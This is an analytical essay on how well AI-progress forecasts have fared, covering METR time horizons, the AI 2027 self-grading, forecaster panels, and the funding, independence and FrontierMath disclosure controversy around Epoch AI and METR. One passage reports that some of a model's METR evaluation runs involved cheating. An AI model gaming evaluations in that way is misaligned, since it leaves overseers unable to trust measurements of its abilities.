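In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades, because even broad abilities take time to spread. They distinguish three stages: inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the slow process of people and organisations adopting those products and changing how they work. Hospitals and other places where mistakes can do serious harm have to move carefully. Companies also need experience to learn what a new tool does well, and much of that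 experience has to come from outside a laboratory.

Surveys give them some support. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of over 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom saw no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. But surveys about past use are weak evidence about far more capable systems, and productivity figures miss much of the value people get from cheap or free chatbots.

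The best-known precedent is the electrification of American factories. Power stations began selling electricity in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied only about 5% of factories' mechanical power in 1900 and about half in 1920. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove all its machines through shafts and belts, so the machines had to stand close to the shafts. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the flow of work. Rearranging a factory required new buildings, new routines and managers who knew how to use them.

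The usual reply is that software spreads much faster than motors, but this doesn't address the main reason the gains from electricity were delayed, which was that factories had to be redesigned. Companies can get access to a chatbot quickly without redesigning how they work. They already have computers and internet connections, and a developer can give every customer a better model on the same day. ChatGPT reached about 100 million users within roughly two months.

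A stronger reply is that AI could do some of the redesigning. Sufficiently capable AI could rewrite a company's procedures, build the software it needs and train its staff, whereas motors could not plan a new factory. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start. Davidson expects short delays in AI research and chip production, which face less regulation and fewer wary customers, and thinks AI well above human ability might remove many of the remaining delays. People would still decide whom to trust, who is liable and what to permit. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to stop at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

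Sarma and colleagues treat the speed of diffusion as one of the main points on which forecasters disagree, and it can easily affect a forecast more than the details of the feedback models do. If AI able to do almost all cognitive work arrives in 2032, the economy changes in the mid-2030s if organisations take three years to reorganise around it, but not until the early 2050s if they take as long as American factories took to go from 5% to 50% electric power.

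## How earlier forecasts have turned out

It will be years before anyone can score a forecast that puts the transformation of the economy in the mid-2030s or the 2050s. But most such forecasts also imply results that come sooner, such as a test score or a level of spending by a certain date, and people can compare these with what happened. For a quantity that grows exponentially, it helps to convert each miss into time:

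lead in months = doubling time in months × log₂(actual value / predicted value)

If a forecaster expects a quantity to double every seven months and it turns out to be four times as large as predicted, it is 14 months ahead of the forecast.

Another check is to compare methods that answered the same question using the same information, because a method can make large errors and still deserve more trust than the others.

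Neither check covers a whole forecast, because someone could predict time horizons perfectly and still be wrong about how long a horizon is enough to transform the economy. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a way to test more of the argument. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels, asked eight experts and ten superforecasters how much progress would speed up, and how society would change, under several hypothetical conditions. If one of those conditions is met, outsiders can score the forecasts of its consequences.

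### METR's seven-month trend

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (March 2025) estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It added that growth might have sped up since 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months.

The table extends both rates from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's measurements follow, with confidence intervals in brackets. The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

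| Model | Seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Measured, original tasks | Measured, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 1.7 hours | 2.5 hours | 2.3 hours (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 hours (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2.4 hours | 4.7 hours | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 5.3 hours (2.8–12) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 3.1 hours | 7.2 hours | – | 12 hours (5–66) |
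| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 3.8 hours | 10 hours | – | at least 16 hours |

The seven-month trend was too slow, but this was hard to see in 2025. On the original tasks, its projections for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie inside the confidence intervals for both models, and in November 2025 METR still described OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as on-trend. In January 2026 METR changed the tasks, which raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered those of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, making the trend steeper. On the newer tasks, the projections for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 lie just below the intervals, though METR's March 2026 correction might bring them back inside.

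The gap was much larger by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon was 3.9 times the projection. The seven-month trend would not have reached 12 hours until March 2027.

Some of this overshoot is probably measurement error. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates how much several choices matter for recent models:

- Other reasonable curves for the relation between task length and success lower the 50% horizon by up to 35%.
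- Leaving out tasks with public descriptions lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.
- Correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but METR cannot rule out anything from 0 to 60%.

A 60% reduction would still leave Opus 4.6 at 4.8 hours, well above the projected 3.1. Applying the reductions of 35%, 40% and 30% together would give 3.3 hours and remove nearly all of the overshoot, but this probably corrects for some of the same error twice, because noisy task lengths are one reason the fitted curve is too flat. Most of the 40% reduction comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. METR thinks those successes were genuine, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the tasks. If the true horizon was about six hours, measurement error explains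 half of the overshoot on a logarithmic scale, and the model was still about seven months ahead of the trend.

The 80% horizon supports the view that progress really was faster. It is further below the longest tasks in METR's set, and better curve fits or less noisy task lengths would mostly raise it. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated this horizon with a doubling time of 170 days and projected that one-month tasks were four years away, which implies a horizon of about 70 minutes in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which came out that month, had an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Naam's figure for the same model, four hours, would make the forecast's error larger.

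Later results are too uncertain to show whether the gap kept growing. R&D World reports that METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. All three are above the 4.9 hours that the seven-month trend gives for that month, but METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement.

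A different time-horizon forecast, for tasks that a model has to do without first writing out its reasoning, failed faster. The forecasters used data up to April 2026, and their median prediction was that the horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, they estimated in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* that GPT-6 Astra was probably already at 15–40 minutes. This estimate is rough because Astra could do nearly all of their tasks.

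### The authors' grading of AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027* contains an unusually large number of dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, compared its predictions for 2025 with what happened. They gave each quantity a pace, where 1 means that it developed on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would rise from $300 billion to $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after publication. It reached $500 billion in October, about six months after publication, so by a simple calculation the pace was about a third.

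The grading covered 15 numerical predictions, on compute, time horizons, benchmark scores, company finances and how much AI speeds up AI research. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, and compute was mostly on schedule. The score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached 74.5%.

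The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all the predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which they consider less informative about how capable AI is becoming. That reason is sensible, but a different one could have justified the higher figure.

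The score for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon progressed at 0.66 times the pace shown on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. The horizon progressed at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model.

Even the better score is only a weak test of the forecast's most distinctive feature, its accelerating curve, because the fastest growth on that curve comes later. The central trajectory reaches an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, at the end of 2026. The horizon would have to double about every seven weeks to get there from Claude Mythos Preview's 3 hours 6 minutes.

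In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* regraded the scenario and put progress at roughly 70–90% of the predicted pace. The update added newer results but removed some old predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, among which the SWE-bench Verified prediction had done badly. It also left out a prediction about the computing budget of China's leading AI company, for lack of data, so some of the increase since the earlier grading may come from the change in which predictions were graded. The largest numerical miss was public concern about AI, which a survey suggested had not risen as predicted. The update also found no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had put in mid-2026.

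The authors were fairly candid in publishing their individual verdicts, disclosing the error in the graph and giving themselves a mediocre overall score. But they also decided what their own vaguer sentences meant, which predictions to keep and how to average the results. For AI's effect on research speed, they estimated both the starting point and the outcome. The AI Futures Project says this prediction scored badly largely because the starting estimate, made before METR's trial found that AI slowed developers down, was too high. Independent graders using a list fixed in advance would give a more reliable result, but they would face the same shortage of data on research speed.

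### Panels and crowds

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for predictions. In a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026, it asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The table compares the median answers with simple extrapolations from that record, using METR's three doubling times, and with the trajectory from *AI 2027*:

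| Forecast | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 11 hours |
| Central *AI 2027* trajectory | about 120 hours |

The experts and superforecasters in effect expected the old seven-month trend to continue. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published the result for Claude Mythos Preview. That result was above the public's median forecast and close to the medians of the other two groups. These forecasts will very probably turn out too low, but the year's final figure also depends on which models METR can measure.

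The same institute's panel did worse on programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. One reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved only one each, though together they had solved three different problems. The 2030 forecast was too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence of how much AI had improved. The institute had also found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three older benchmarks.

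A group with shorter timelines did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly recruited through an AI newsletter and social media. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median predictions for the end of 2025:

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
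|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were good except on Cybench, where some respondents had judged by how hard the test seemed instead of extrapolating its scores. The revenue forecast was much worse. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but that explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given only $19 billion.

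People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later. Someone who expects them later may agree about next year's benchmark scores but think those scores are weak evidence of when AI will be able to do most work. We therefore can't judge whose date to believe from one year of good benchmark forecasts.

### Expectations for research speed in 2026

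Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected AI to speed up AI research substantially in 2026, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15–1.3 times. METR then estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before.

The comparison is weaker evidence against the earlier forecasts than it appears. METR thought that AI probably caused most but not all of the acceleration, which would put AI's own contribution below 1.9. METR would also not have been surprised if the total were only 1.3. Mowshowitz is too quick to call the result several months ahead of *AI 2027*, because the scenario's figure of 1.9 for the end of 2026 covers only the speed-up from AI. The forecasts of little acceleration were probably too low for Anthropic, but the Epoch Capabilities Index has grown steadily, which gives no clear sign that they were too low for the industry.

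Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author changed his forecast for 2026 during the year. He had expected progress to be a bit slower than in 2025, but after seeing models complete very large programming tasks, he expected it to be considerably faster.

At least one forecast was too high rather than too low. Before METR measured Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used the model's score on Anthropic's capability index to predict an 80% horizon of about six hours. METR measured about half that. Todd had called this result a key test of whether progress was accelerating, and doubted that AI's help to researchers could explain such a jump.

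### Which kinds of forecast have done best

Forecasts have been most accurate for countable things that take years to build. Cotra's projections of spending and chip prices were fairly close, chip supply grew at a rate within Epoch AI's projected range, and *AI 2027* was mostly right about compute. But the 2018 estimate that training compute doubled every 3.4 months soon proved too fast, and Cotra greatly underestimated algorithmic progress. The record therefore supports projecting chips and data centres a few years ahead more than projecting effective compute.

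Forecasts of test results have usually been right that scores would rise quickly, but many have underestimated how quickly. Extrapolating the most recent trend has tended to do better than assuming a return to a slower one. This lesson is tentative because it comes from a short period in which progress sped up. If progress slowed, extrapolating the most recent trend would make forecasts too high.

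Adding judgement to a model has sometimes helped. Eli Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, while the *AI 2027* model gave December 2028. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate, but no such coder exists yet, so the forecast is still unresolved.

Forecast dates for human-level or transformative AI have moved a lot, but these changes don't show whether the forecasts were right. Sarma and colleagues write that estimates based on the criteria used by Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts, moved from about 50 years away to about five years away as of 2025. The AI Futures authors moved their dates later during 2025, even though models were beating METR's seven-month trend. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Moving a date later while test results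 improve quickly need not be a mistake, because a forecaster may have learned that good test results help less with real work than expected, as Naam argues from OpenAI's data.

### Why the record is thin

Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to judge how well calibrated it is. Checking whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time requires dozens of such forecasts on separate questions. Most of the examples here are single medians from the past two years.

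The forecasts are also not independent, because METR's time horizons, the capability indices and the benchmark surveys measure many of the same models on similar programming and mathematics tasks. When reasoning models improved faster than expected in these fields, many forecasts failed for the same reason. Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, revenue and coding speed-ups gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder. But he had chosen the inputs to all three, and the authors acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

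People also remember successes better than failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* praises a forecast that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Much of it came true, although AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy about three years earlier than he predicted, and the rise in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. The forecast is impressive, but readers returned to it because it had done well. *2025 in AI predictions* collected predictions from many people, and several of the bolder ones were wrong. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open math problems, in 2025. Another offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have human-level AI by the end of that year.

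The record of forecasts for transformative AI itself is biased in a way that better record-keeping can't fix. Transformative AI has not arrived, so every forecast date that has passed was too early, while no one can yet show that a forecast of 2050 is too late. Counting failed forecasts would therefore make long timelines look more accurate than short ones, even if transformative AI were a year away.

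## Who does this research, who funds it and what skills it needs

Few forecasts have resolved, so readers mostly have to judge them by the data behind them. Two small nonprofits produce much of that data. Epoch AI records compute, chips, spending and benchmark scores, and METR measures time horizons. Donors fund most of their work, and both depend in some way on the companies they study.

### How Epoch AI grew

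Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. Open Philanthropy gave $42,000 to help the group, led by Jaime Sevilla, expand. The money went through AI Safety Support, a charity that helped people enter the field.

After the success of their 2022 study of training compute across three eras, the volunteers set up an organisation in April that year. Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues introduced it in June in *Announcing Epoch* (2022), which named seven founders and offered $60,000 to $80,000 for the first full-time jobs. Rethink Priorities, a larger research nonprofit, acted as its fiscal sponsor, meaning that it received Epoch's grants and handled its administration. In its impact report for 2022, Epoch listed 13 staff, equivalent to nine full-time employees, and $1.96 million in funding,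 all from Open Philanthropy.

Epoch AI's founders wanted to clarify when and how transformative AI would be developed. The organization now describes its goal more broadly, as improving society's understanding of AI, and much of its work consists of public databases that people with no interest in transformative AI also use.

### The grants

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has remained the main donor. The amounts below come from Epoch AI's *Funders*, a list of donations of at least $70,000:

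| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | general support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | "worldview investigations" about AI |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | general support |
| April 2024 (the funder gives February 2025) | $4,132,488 | general support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | general support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | public tracker of data centres |
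| July 2026 | $600,000 | computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | general support |

The grants total about $47.8 million, and the latest is almost as large as all the earlier ones combined. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the same amounts for the 2022 and 2023 general grants.

Epoch AI and its funder give different dates for the $4,132,488 grant. In *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for many of Open Philanthropy's grants, dates it to February 2025 and spreads it over two years. This is almost certainly one grant with two dates, because the amounts match to the dollar and Good Ventures describes the grant as following the support of April 2023, with no other general grant in between. The date doesn't affect the total, but it does affect the figure for 2025, which is about $8.6 million with Epoch AI's dates and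 about $12.7 million with the funder's date for this grant. The figure of $8.5 million for April 2025 comes from Epoch AI.

### Kinds of partnership

Over 90% of Coefficient Giving's funding for Epoch AI is general support, which lets Epoch AI choose its own questions. Some grants are restricted to one question, such as the $70,000 grant of March 2025 to measure how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements*, Epoch AI planned a tournament in which human mathematicians would attempt some of the problems.

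Other organisations pay for work as customers. According to Sevilla in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, commissioned work on compute trends and received a short private report, while Epoch AI published the data it had collected. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath under different terms, which give it ownership of the problems. Investors and officials can also pay Epoch AI a retainer for answers within 24 hours. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* lists the EU AI Office, the investment firm Sequoia Capital and a research unit of the hedge fund Bridgewater as past or present clients.

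Epoch AI also supplies data to the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University, so the two are not independent sources. If both give the same figure for a model's training compute, the figure in the AI Index may have come from Epoch AI.

Collaborations with universities usually produce joint papers. Neil Thompson, who leads the FutureTech group at MIT, advised Epoch AI when it started, and its co-founder Tamay Besiroglu had worked in his laboratory. Thompson later co-authored the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Such partnerships give a small institute access to academic expertise, but they also mean that the same few people write many of the papers forecasters cite.

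Companies also collaborate on research. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index ranks Google DeepMind's models, but this conflict of interest is milder than it sounds because anyone can fit the published formula to public benchmark scores and compare the rankings. Outsiders can't check results from a secret test this way.

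### METR and its free computing credits

METR separated from another AI safety nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, in 2023 and had about 30 staff when The Indian Express profiled it in 2026. Its first large grant came from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR lists many other donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the British government's AI Security Institute, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

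METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts a large quantity of free tokens, which it uses to run the companies' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. It also refuses payment for its assessments of risks from particular models, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from employees of AI companies. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, it was willing to accept donations from employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. It now refuses all donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction.

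Epoch AI takes payment from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. METR is more financially independent of these companies but depends on them more for access. Epoch AI could continue most of its work on chips and data centres even if every developer stopped speaking to it, but METR could not test an unreleased model without the developer's consent. Even a company that had never paid METR could respond to findings it disliked by withdrawing the tokens it provides or offering less access next time.

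Researchers with access to companies' data also have to keep some of it secret. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, ranging from public information to information that only a few METR staff can see. Such rules make companies more willing to share data, but they prevent outsiders from checking some conclusions, as happened when Anthropic removed evidence from METR's October study.

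### Reliance on one funder

The other donations on Epoch AI's list total about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied about 96% of the listed money. Its share of total income is lower, because the list leaves out small gifts, a Schmidt Sciences grant of unstated size, and client payments. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $4 billion in grants since 2014, according to Ohio State's *Event Recap*, a university summary for researchers seeking funds. The relationship is still very unequal, because Epoch AI has received only a little over 1% of that amount.

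There is little sign that the dominant funder, Open Philanthropy, has influenced results directly by rewarding findings it likes. Cotra and Davidson both worked there when they wrote their models, and Epoch AI's data later showed that their assumed rate of algorithmic progress was far too low. Open Philanthropy's *Scientific Innovation Tools and Techniques* lists a grant of $10,080,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose panels have expected slower progress than Epoch AI's trends implied.

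The funder more plausibly has a subtler influence, on which questions researchers study. It made its early grants to Epoch AI to address potential risks from advanced AI, and a donor with that concern has more reason to pay for measurements of frontier models than for studies of how slowly ordinary firms adopt them. Forecasts of transformative AI need both kinds of evidence. Epoch AI has begun polling people about how they use AI, which helps, but data on compute are still far better than data on adoption.

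Staff also move between the organisations. Cotra went from Open Philanthropy to METR, and Jean-Stanislas Denain from Epoch AI to METR. Lennart Heim, another co-founder of Epoch AI, worked at RAND, which published the review by Sarma and colleagues. People who have worked together may share untested assumptions, so agreement between these organisations is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be. They don't all think alike, though. Marius Hobbhahn left Epoch AI to found Apollo Research, which studies the dangers of AI systems that deceive people, while Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work.

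Epoch AI also has a financial interest, because it invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares. It discloses these shares, which are part of a diversified portfolio, and argues that any gains would give it more money in the futures where its work matters most. That is a sensible hedge, but an institute that publishes forecasts of AI growth would look more impartial without the shares.

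### The late disclosure about FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and most people understood it to be a private test. On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model with a score of 25.2% on the test, up from a previous best of 2.0%. The same day, Epoch AI updated its paper, which had not mentioned OpenAI in its first four versions, to thank the company for its support.

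The details came out a month later, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned set of 50.

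Accounts differ on what the contributors knew. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* relays the post's claim that more than 60 mathematicians did not know about OpenAI's role. Besiroglu replied to the post that Epoch AI had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Sevilla later wrote that Epoch AI had disclosed OpenAI's funding to contributors who explicitly asked. Besiroglu said the contract forbade naming OpenAI until around the launch of o3, but Epoch AI's clarification adds that the contract never prevented it from telling contributors that the sponsor was an AI company. So the contract explains why Epoch AI kept the name secret, but not why it failed to tell all the contributors that a company was involved. Besiroglu called this a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder.

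It matters who holds the answers because OpenAI could train a model on them, which would make the score meaningless. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to do this, and critics asked for the promise in writing. One contributor asked how anyone could check whether OpenAI kept even a written promise. OpenAI could also keep the problems out of training but test dozens of experimental models on them and continue with whichever did best. That would gradually fit its methods to the test and give it a research tool that its rivals lacked. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. Commenters on the LessWrong post also objected to this kind of use. One guessed that some contributors had hoped to help warn of dangerous abilities, not to help a company improve its models.

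One commenter defended FrontierMath by arguing that the value of informing the world probably outweighs any speed-up. That may be a good reason to build the benchmark, but it isn't a reason to hide the sponsor. Forecasters also had a practical stake, because surveys ask people to predict FrontierMath scores, and a benchmark that favours one developer would distort comparisons between companies.

The main technical safeguard is the set of 50 problems for which OpenAI receives the questions but not the solutions. Besiroglu spoke of this set as if it already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that it was still under development. A set this small would expose wholesale cheating but could miss an advantage of five or ten percentage points. If a model solves 25% of the problems, chance alone can easily move its score on 50 of them by 12 points in either direction. If a model reached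 25% by cheating and its true score was 2%, it would solve about one of the 50 instead of 12 or 13.

Epoch AI has also changed its rules for future benchmarks, promising to keep ownership of them, offer AI companies equal access, tell contributors about sponsors before they start work, and name the funders at release. It publishes a list of clients whose contracts exceed about $30,000, but not the amounts. Our World in Data, a website that republishes the scores, now discloses OpenAI's funding beside them.

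These rules would probably have prevented the original problem, but they do not undo it. In June 2025, Sevilla conceded that OpenAI was still the only AI company with access to FrontierMath and would also have access to its harder fourth tier. He also conceded that this had lowered confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. OpenAI remains a customer and in 2026 was a client for an audit of the FrontierMath data.

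### From a question to a published estimate

This research takes a mixture of skills that few people learn in one place. For example, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 4× a year from the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, from roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents to 400,000 and then 1.7 million. An analyst who wanted to reproduce that estimate would need to combine several of these skills.

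Analysts first have to find the evidence, such as OpenAI's disclosure of its data centres' electrical capacity (0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts). In an early advertisement for a research analyst, Epoch AI mainly wanted someone to extract information from machine-learning papers and maintain datasets. The range of sources has since grown. In March 2026, Epoch advertised a *(Senior) Researcher* job that may involve studying supply chains, data centres or company earnings. Experience with surveys, stock analysis, or maps and satellite data is an advantage.

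Dates cause many errors at this stage. Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ended in January 2026, so an analyst who plots its sales as those of calendar 2026 shifts the series by almost a year. Companies also announce data centres long before they switch them on, so adding planned capacity to working capacity overstates growth.

**Knowing the hardware.** Dividing gigawatts by chips gives about 2,000 watts per H100-equivalent in 2023 and about 1,100 in 2025, because newer chips do more calculation for the same power. An analyst who used 2,000 watts for both years would get 950,000 H100-equivalents for 2025 and growth of 3.1× a year instead of 4.1×. Epoch AI has advertised for a computing hardware specialist, but it lists hardware knowledge only as "nice to have" for some other jobs, since colleagues can check one another's conversions.

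No one outside OpenAI knows exactly which chips it had installed. Epoch AI wants its researchers to be comfortable with such uncertainty, and its 2026 advertisement mentions estimating compute, power supply and future capabilities from limited data. If the first and last chip counts each have a standard error of about 25%, and the errors are independent, the growth rate could plausibly be from 3.0× to 5.6× a year. If both counts are too high by the same percentage, the growth rate doesn't change. A good analyst therefore checks which errors the two counts share before calculating a range.

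The three points lie almost exactly on a line on a logarithmic plot, which tempts people into false confidence. With only three points, the correct interval is the slope plus or minus almost 13 standard errors, which gives 3.3–5.2× a year. A common shortcut uses two standard errors, which assumes plenty of data and here gives only 4.0–4.3×. Neither interval includes the uncertainty about the chips.

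In its 2026 advertisement, Epoch AI also asks for experience with bootstrapping, in which the analyst draws many random samples from the data, with repeats, and refits the trend to each. The method works well with dozens of models but badly with OpenAI's three points, because one sample in nine would contain the same point three times and so have no slope. Applicants for Epoch AI's *Senior Researcher, Data Insights* job in 2025 also had to know hierarchical modelling and have opinions about when to use it. A hierarchical model would estimate growth for several companies at once and pull the least certain estimates towards the average. That would help with OpenAI's three points, provided the companies are alike.

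Researchers need similar restraint when comparing models. A curve with three adjustable parameters can pass through any three points, so a perfect fit would not show that OpenAI's growth was speeding up.

**Writing the code.** The calculation itself needs only a short program, but a database of thousands of models needs software that others can rerun and check. When Epoch AI advertised its *Researcher, Benchmark Reviews* job in July 2026, it wanted candidates who were comfortable using coding agents "without delegating your judgment". An agent can estimate the number of chips from power capacity in seconds, for example, but a person still has to check that it hasn't counted data centres that haven't been built.

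**Understanding machine learning.** The analyst also has to know that only part of this capacity goes into any one training run. Epoch AI asks some of its researchers to judge whether technical claims, such as DeepSeek's reported training costs for R1, are credible. A typical error is to compare one company's final training run with another's entire research budget.

Forecasting AI's economic effects requires growth economics, because the forecaster has to model who would pay for the next data centre and how output responds as AI takes over tasks. In an advertisement online by early 2025, Epoch AI sought an economist to work on such models and write two to four major reports a year. It required extensive experience with economic theory and research. The effect of automating half of all work depends on how much the remaining half limits output, but someone without this training might assume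 that output doubles.

The write-up needs to give readers the estimate, its range, the date it refers to and the rule for what counts as OpenAI's capacity. Epoch AI asks its benchmark reviewers for nearly publishable first drafts and expects at least one new assessment every two weeks.

Publication also lets outsiders check the work. One small donor on the funding website Manifund thought Epoch AI had wrongly counted all of a model's parameters when only some were active for each token. Epoch AI replied in its newsletter, and the donor found its argument for the method compelling. Some errors, such as the rounded constant in the Chinchilla formula, are found only when someone redoes the work.

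### What the advertisements leave out

Epoch AI's job advertisements for researchers in 2025 and 2026 didn't require a doctorate, and several invited applications "regardless of background, experience, or credentials". Published papers were helpful but not required for the senior data job in 2025, and the same was true of journal articles for the economist job. Anson Ho had a bachelor's degree in physics when he became a founder of Epoch AI, and he later led the best-known study of algorithmic progress in language models.

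The openness has limits. In its March 2026 advertisement, Epoch AI invites everyone to apply but says in the first line that it wants experienced researchers. One of its teams requires earlier research on hardware, data centres, benchmarks or another part of AI development. The advertisement is inconsistent about programming, calling it a strong requirement for all candidates but optional for the benchmarking team. Newcomers have had other ways into the field, such as Epoch AI's part-time *Associate Data Analyst* job of April 2025, at $30 to $50 an hour.

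METR relies more on tests than credentials when hiring. According to its *Careers* page, candidates may have to pass a programming screen, complete tasks at home and work in its office for about two days. METR pays them for the tests and the office trial.

None of the full-time research jobs described here requires a scored record of past forecasts. Epoch AI asks for forecasting skill, but an applicant could show it in other ways. This is understandable because most of the daily work is measurement. However, the skills employers ask for are not necessarily the ones that make forecasts accurate. Someone could be excellent at estimating last year's compute and no better than others at predicting what AI will do with it.

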